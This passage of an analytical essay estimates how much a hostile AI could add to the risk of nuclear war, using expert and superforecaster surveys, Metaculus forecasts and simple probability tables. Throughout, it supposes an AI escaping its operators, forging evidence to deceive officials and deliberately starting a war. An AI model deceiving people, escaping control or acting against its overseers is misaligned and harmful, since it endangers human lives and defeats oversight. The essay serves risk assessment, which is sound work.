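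Work on the two dangers competes for attention and money. Singer calls efforts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons symbolic, and argues that governments should spend less effort on that and more on controlling weapons that shorten the time for a decision. But many precautions reduce both dangers. A second independent sensor, a working hotline and more time to decide all help, whether a chatbot produces a false report by mistake or on purpose. The measures that help only against a hostile AI are mainly ways to detect hidden aims or stop a system from spreading, and AI companies have other reasons to adopt them.

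Other possible causes of nuclear war slightly reduce the risk that a hostile AI adds, because it can't start a war that has already happened. If those causes gave a 5% chance of nuclear war over some period, they would reduce the hostile AI's contribution by about a twentieth.

The effect in the other direction could be much larger. In the earlier invented example, where one false alarm in twenty came during a crisis, an average alarm had a 1 in 680 chance of fooling all three people. If arms racing and AI errors doubled the time that nuclear powers spent in crisis, the chance would rise to about 1 in 360. A hostile AI that could choose when to act would also have more opportunities. The same crises could therefore increase the number of percentage points a hostile AI adds to the risk, although a sceptic can say that the proportional increase would be smaller because ordinary AI had already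 raised the existing risk.

Ordinary errors could also make deliberate deception by a hostile AI harder to detect. CNN's sources described mistakes like the one about the Chinese ship as not uncommon. If a hostile AI had invented that cargo on purpose, the official who caught it would have seen the same false report and probably assumed it was an ordinary chatbot error.

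## How much would a hostile AI add, in numbers?

Nobody has measured how likely a hostile AI is to start a nuclear war, so any figure for the added risk depends on guesses. Simple calculations are still useful because they show which guesses matter most and whether a high existing risk makes the added risk small.

This section bases its estimate of the existing risk mostly on a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a track record of unusually accurate forecasts. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. Some respondents may have included hostile AI in their forecasts, so these figures could slightly overstate the existing risk. The AI inputs in the calculations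 are all invented.

### A separate cause of war

Suppose first that a hostile AI would cause a war independently of the other causes, for example by breaking into a launch system when there is no crisis. Let b be the existing risk of nuclear war and a the chance that the AI causes one. The chance that the other causes don't produce a war is 1 − b, and the chance that the AI doesn't is 1 − a. The chance of avoiding war is therefore (1 − b)(1 − a), and the total risk is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − a). Subtracting b gives the added risk, a(1 − b), which is the chance that the AI causes a war that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

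The table shows the result when a is 1%.

| Existing risk | Total risk | Added risk, in percentage points | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 0.99 | 99% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 0.95 | 19% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 0.5 | 1% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The AI would add almost as many percentage points to an existing risk of 5% as to one of 1%. The sceptic's argument sounds convincing because the proportional increase, shown in the last column, is about five times smaller at 5%. The addition becomes tiny only when war is nearly certain anyway, and few specialists think it is. Three-quarters of the experts in the survey put the chance of a catastrophe at 18.5% or less, and at 18.5% the AI would still add 0.8 points.

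Forecasts for smaller nuclear wars are higher. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war by 2050?* (tetraspace, 2020) had a forecast of 25% in late 2025, with 501 forecasters. An a of 1% would then add 0.75 percentage points. But a and b have to refer to the same event. Causing a single detonation is easier than causing a catastrophe, so a should be higher here too.

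The sceptic may still be right that the added risk is small, but only if a is small, and a high existing risk doesn't show that it is. Someone who believes people are very likely to blunder into nuclear war also has to explain why the same people would be good at stopping an AI from causing one. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some of them may have been more pessimistic in general. Still, the sceptic's combination of a high nuclear risk and a very low AI risk seems to have been unusual.

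### Breaking the AI's chance into steps

To cause a nuclear catastrophe on purpose, a capable hostile AI would have to be at large, try to start a nuclear war, and succeed. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives *a*, the chance of such a catastrophe.

| Step | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| A capable hostile AI is at large by 2045 | 5% | 20% |
| It tries to start a nuclear war | 10% | 30% |
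| It succeeds | 10% | 20% |
| All three happen | 0.05% | 1.2% |

None of these guesses is extreme, yet the high result is 24 times the low one. If the existing risk is 5%, the low result would add about 0.05 percentage points and the high result about 1.1.

Each chance in the table assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. An AI that had escaped its operators would be unusually capable, and a careful one would try to start a nuclear war only if it expected to succeed. An AI that made the attempt should therefore have a higher chance of success than a hostile AI picked at random.

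The second step is the hardest to estimate from the evidence. For the third, we at least know about the codes, crews and independent sensors that an AI would have to get past or deceive. People have forecast the first, though they disagree. Holz, of the Doomsday Clock board, put the chance that a superintelligent AI escapes by 2050 at 10% to 20%. A comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a post about the 2022 tournament, cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 13 members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%.

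The estimate for the second step rests only on arguments about what an AI with unknown aims would want. An estimate of 1% might be reasonable if most hostile AIs would need the power grid, but someone could defend 50% if many would face shutdown or want mass death for its own sake. Putting 1% in the low column and 50% in the high one, with everything else unchanged, gives 0.005% and 2%, a 400-fold difference.

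The three steps also leave out wars that an AI would cause unintentionally. A government might fire nuclear weapons at the AI, or the AI might turn two governments against each other and lose control of the result. If a hostile AI at large had a 2% chance of causing such a war, the low total would triple, from 0.05% to about 0.15%.

On the other hand, one nuclear explosion would not by itself count as a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues asked respondents how their forecasts would change if they knew that somebody would deliberately detonate a nuclear weapon, outside a test, by 2030. The median expert's forecast of catastrophe would rise fourfold, which would take a 5% forecast to about 20%. So if "it succeeds" means only that one weapon goes off, the high total of 1.2% falls to about 0.24% for a catastrophe. That reduction is probably too large for an AI that wanted mass death, because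 it would keep trying to escalate the war after the first explosion.

### Making existing crises worse

If a hostile AI launched nuclear weapons itself, it would make sense to add a separate risk to the existing risk of nuclear war. An AI that exploited crises people had started would have more effect when there were more crises, so multiplying the existing risk makes more sense in that case.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that such an AI appears, and that it would triple the risk of war. If the existing risk is 5%, there is a 90% chance that it stays at 5% and a 10% chance that it rises to 15%, for an average of 6%, which is an increase of one percentage point. If the existing risk is 1%, the average is 1.2%, an increase of only 0.2 points. On these assumptions, a hostile AI adds more risk when the existing risk is higher, which is the opposite of what the sceptic concludes.

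Multiplying the probability of war directly doesn't work when the existing risk is high, since tripling 50% would give 150%. A better method is to triple the rate at which wars start. The chance of avoiding war over the period then equals the chance of avoiding it over three such periods in a row at the original rate. If the existing risk is b, that chance falls from 1 − b to (1 − b)³.

| Existing risk | Risk if the AI appears | Added risk, given a 10% chance that it appears |
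|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.20 points |
| 5% | 14.3% | 0.93 points |
| 10% | 27.1% | 1.71 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 3.75 points |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.99 points |

The risk the AI adds grows until the existing risk reaches about 42%, then shrinks because fewer cases remain in which the world would otherwise have stayed at peace. But even when the existing risk is 90%, the AI adds about five times as much as it does when the existing risk is 1%.

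A threefold increase may be too high an estimate, because an AI could not make every kind of nuclear war more likely. A forged video makes little difference to a leader who has already decided to use nuclear weapons. If the AI could triple only half of a 5% risk, the total would rise to 10% instead of 15%, and the addition would be about half a point. The share of the risk that an AI could triple is a guess. Metaculus reports that in 2022 its professional forecasters considered an accident or a response to a false alarm the most likely way for nuclear escalation to begin. The experts in the 2024 survey thought an inadvertent detonation by 2030 (1.3%) about as likely as a deliberate one (1%).

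Some hostile AIs might lower the risk of nuclear war, because they would benefit from peace while they depended on people. If four out of five hostile AIs would cut the risk by a tenth and the fifth would triple it, a hostile AI would on average multiply the risk by 1.32. With a 10% chance that one appears, an existing risk of 5% would then become 5.16%. The peaceful AIs do little to offset the dangerous one, because even a perfect peacekeeper could remove only the 5 percentage points of risk that already exist, while an AI that wanted a war could add up to 95.

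### What would count as a meaningful addition?

To judge whether half a percentage point is a lot, we can start by comparing it with the reductions in risk that nuclear specialists think are worth paying for.

One policy in the 2024 survey would have every nuclear-armed state carry out a fail-safe review, a search for ways its own systems could cause an accidental or mistaken launch. The median expert thought this would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20%. A 20% reduction in the median forecast of 5% is one percentage point. But when Williams and colleagues calculated the reduction in percentage points for each expert separately, the median was half a point. The figures differ because the expert with the median forecast need not be the one with the median percentage reduction. Among superforecasters, the median reduction was a tenth of a point.

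Both groups still valued the reviews highly. Respondents ranked nine policies by how much they would like a non-profit to receive $500 million to get each one adopted, and about 61% of the experts and 62% of the superforecasters put fail-safe reviews in their top three. People who would give a policy such high priority for that much money, while thinking it would remove only 0.1 to 1 point of risk, should also regard an increase of that size as meaningful. By this standard, the high guess of 1.1 points is clearly meaningful, but the low guess of 0.05 points is too small.

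The survey also included a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would jointly assess the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, and would stop using high-risk AI there. The median expert again expected a 20% reduction, or half a percentage point when calculated for each person separately. The superforecasters expected 7%, or 0.04 points. These figures aren't estimates of the risk from hostile AI, because the policy would mostly prevent errors by AI that governments had installed themselves and would do nothing about an AI that forged evidence from outside.

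Wars and the spread of nuclear weapons provide another comparison. The experts estimated how likely various events were by 2030 and how much each would change their forecast of catastrophe. From these answers we can roughly calculate how far their 5% forecast would fall if they learned that an event would not happen. For example, they gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and thought it would raise the risk to 11.5%, so it accounts for 2.9 of the 5 points (25% of 11.5%). The other 2.1 points come from the 75% of cases without an invasion, so the risk in those cases is about 2.8%. Ruling out an invasion would therefore lower the forecast by about 2.2 points.

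| Event by 2030 | Chance | Relative risk | Fall in the 5% if it were ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 2.2 points |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 0.8 points |
| Russian-American fighting kills 500 people | 5% | 3.1 | 0.6 points |
| A non-state group acquires nuclear weapons | 1% | 2 | 0.05 points |

The last column is approximate, because it combines medians from questions answered by partly different groups of experts. It also doesn't isolate the effect of each event. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, would be a sign that relations between China and the United States had already broken down, and the experts could take that into account. For the policies, though, Williams and colleagues asked only about causal effects.

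By this comparison, the low guess makes hostile AI about as serious as the possibility of terrorists or another non-state group getting a nuclear weapon, and the high guess makes it more serious than an Iranian bomb. Governments go to great lengths to prevent both. A fair objection to relying on the low guess is that people fear nuclear terrorism mainly because it might destroy one city, not because it might lead to 10 million deaths. Going by the table, a threefold multiplier would make the appearance of a hostile AI roughly as alarming as open fighting between Russia and the United States. That seems reasonable if the AI was trying to start a nuclear war, but much too high otherwise.

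### Forecasts of a nuclear war caused by AI

Nobody appears to have published a forecast that isolates the chance of a nuclear war caused by AI, hostile or otherwise.

Metaculus has questions close to this one. One by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?*, stood at 30% in October 2025, with only 34 forecasters. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A related question gave an 8% chance of a third world war by the same point. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the gap suggests forecasters think deterrence could fail without a world war, perhaps because one country gains an overwhelming advantage. Neither question distinguishes between a hostile AI and a government that uses AI to get ahead of its rivals.

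At the end of 2024, the forecast on the Metaculus question *If there's a non-test detonation of a state's nuclear weapon by 2050* was a 21% chance that the first such detonation would be accidental or unauthorised. That category would presumably include a direct launch by a hostile AI, but also a launch by a mutinous officer or the accidental detonation of a dropped bomb. Only 15 people had made a forecast, so the figure is weak evidence about AI.

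In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked professional forecasters about AI and nuclear weapons, but not about the chance that AI would cause nuclear weapons to be used. The forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would find out by 2038. They gave China only 15% because they expected it to be better at keeping this secret, though they thought it more likely to do it. One forecaster gave China a 70% chance of doing it but only a 15% chance that this would become public.

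A question about a nuclear war caused by AI would be even harder to settle. If a hostile AI deceived a president with forged evidence, investigators might never discover the forgery, and after a large war there might be nobody to investigate. Forecasters would have to estimate both how likely an AI was to cause a war and how likely people were to find out that it had, so a low figure would be only weakly reassuring. This difficulty may be one reason why such a forecast is missing.

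### Extinction by AI and by nuclear war

Forecasters compared the total dangers of AI and nuclear weapons in the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in each risk, argued in teams for several months. According to the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction through nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.074%, and the median nuclear specialist put it at 0.55%. For extinction through AI, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI specialists. For both superforecasters and specialists, the AI estimate was about five times the nuclear one.

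Superforecasters rated AI a more likely cause of extinction than nuclear weapons, but they reversed that order for catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, giving nuclear weapons 4% and AI 2.13%. This is partly because the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, nuclear war is very unlikely to leave so few, and participants may have given AI the highest extinction risk because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

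These forecasts also put a rough upper limit on the figures for hostile AI. If an AI started a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity, that would count as an AI catastrophe, and some of the teams mentioned nuclear war as one way AI could cause one. A superforecaster who gave a 2.13% chance of any AI catastrophe by 2100 therefore couldn't consistently give a higher chance of this kind. Their figure for it must be lower, because the 2.13% also covers engineered pathogens and people misusing AI. The limit doesn't apply to smaller nuclear wars, such as one that killed 10 million people. That many deaths counted as a catastrophe in the 2024 survey, but they would be little more than a thousandth of humanity.

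Participants last updated these forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the effect of advanced AI on nuclear risk among the things participants were unsure about. They also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it did so in 2025. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, which they had thought only 13% likely, their forecasts of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled. Anyone who now expects AGI well before 2070 has reason to start from the higher figure. However, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every risk. That skill may go with forecasting accurately, but nobody has shown that it does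 for events so far ahead.

Even these old numbers bear on the claim that the nuclear part of the AI threat matters little. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction through AI at 0.38% and the chance of nuclear extinction from any cause at only 0.074%. The nuclear figure includes the case where a hostile AI wipes out humanity with nuclear weapons, so at least four-fifths of their estimate for AI must come from something other than nuclear war. The nuclear part could therefore be a small share of the AI threat because the rest is so large.
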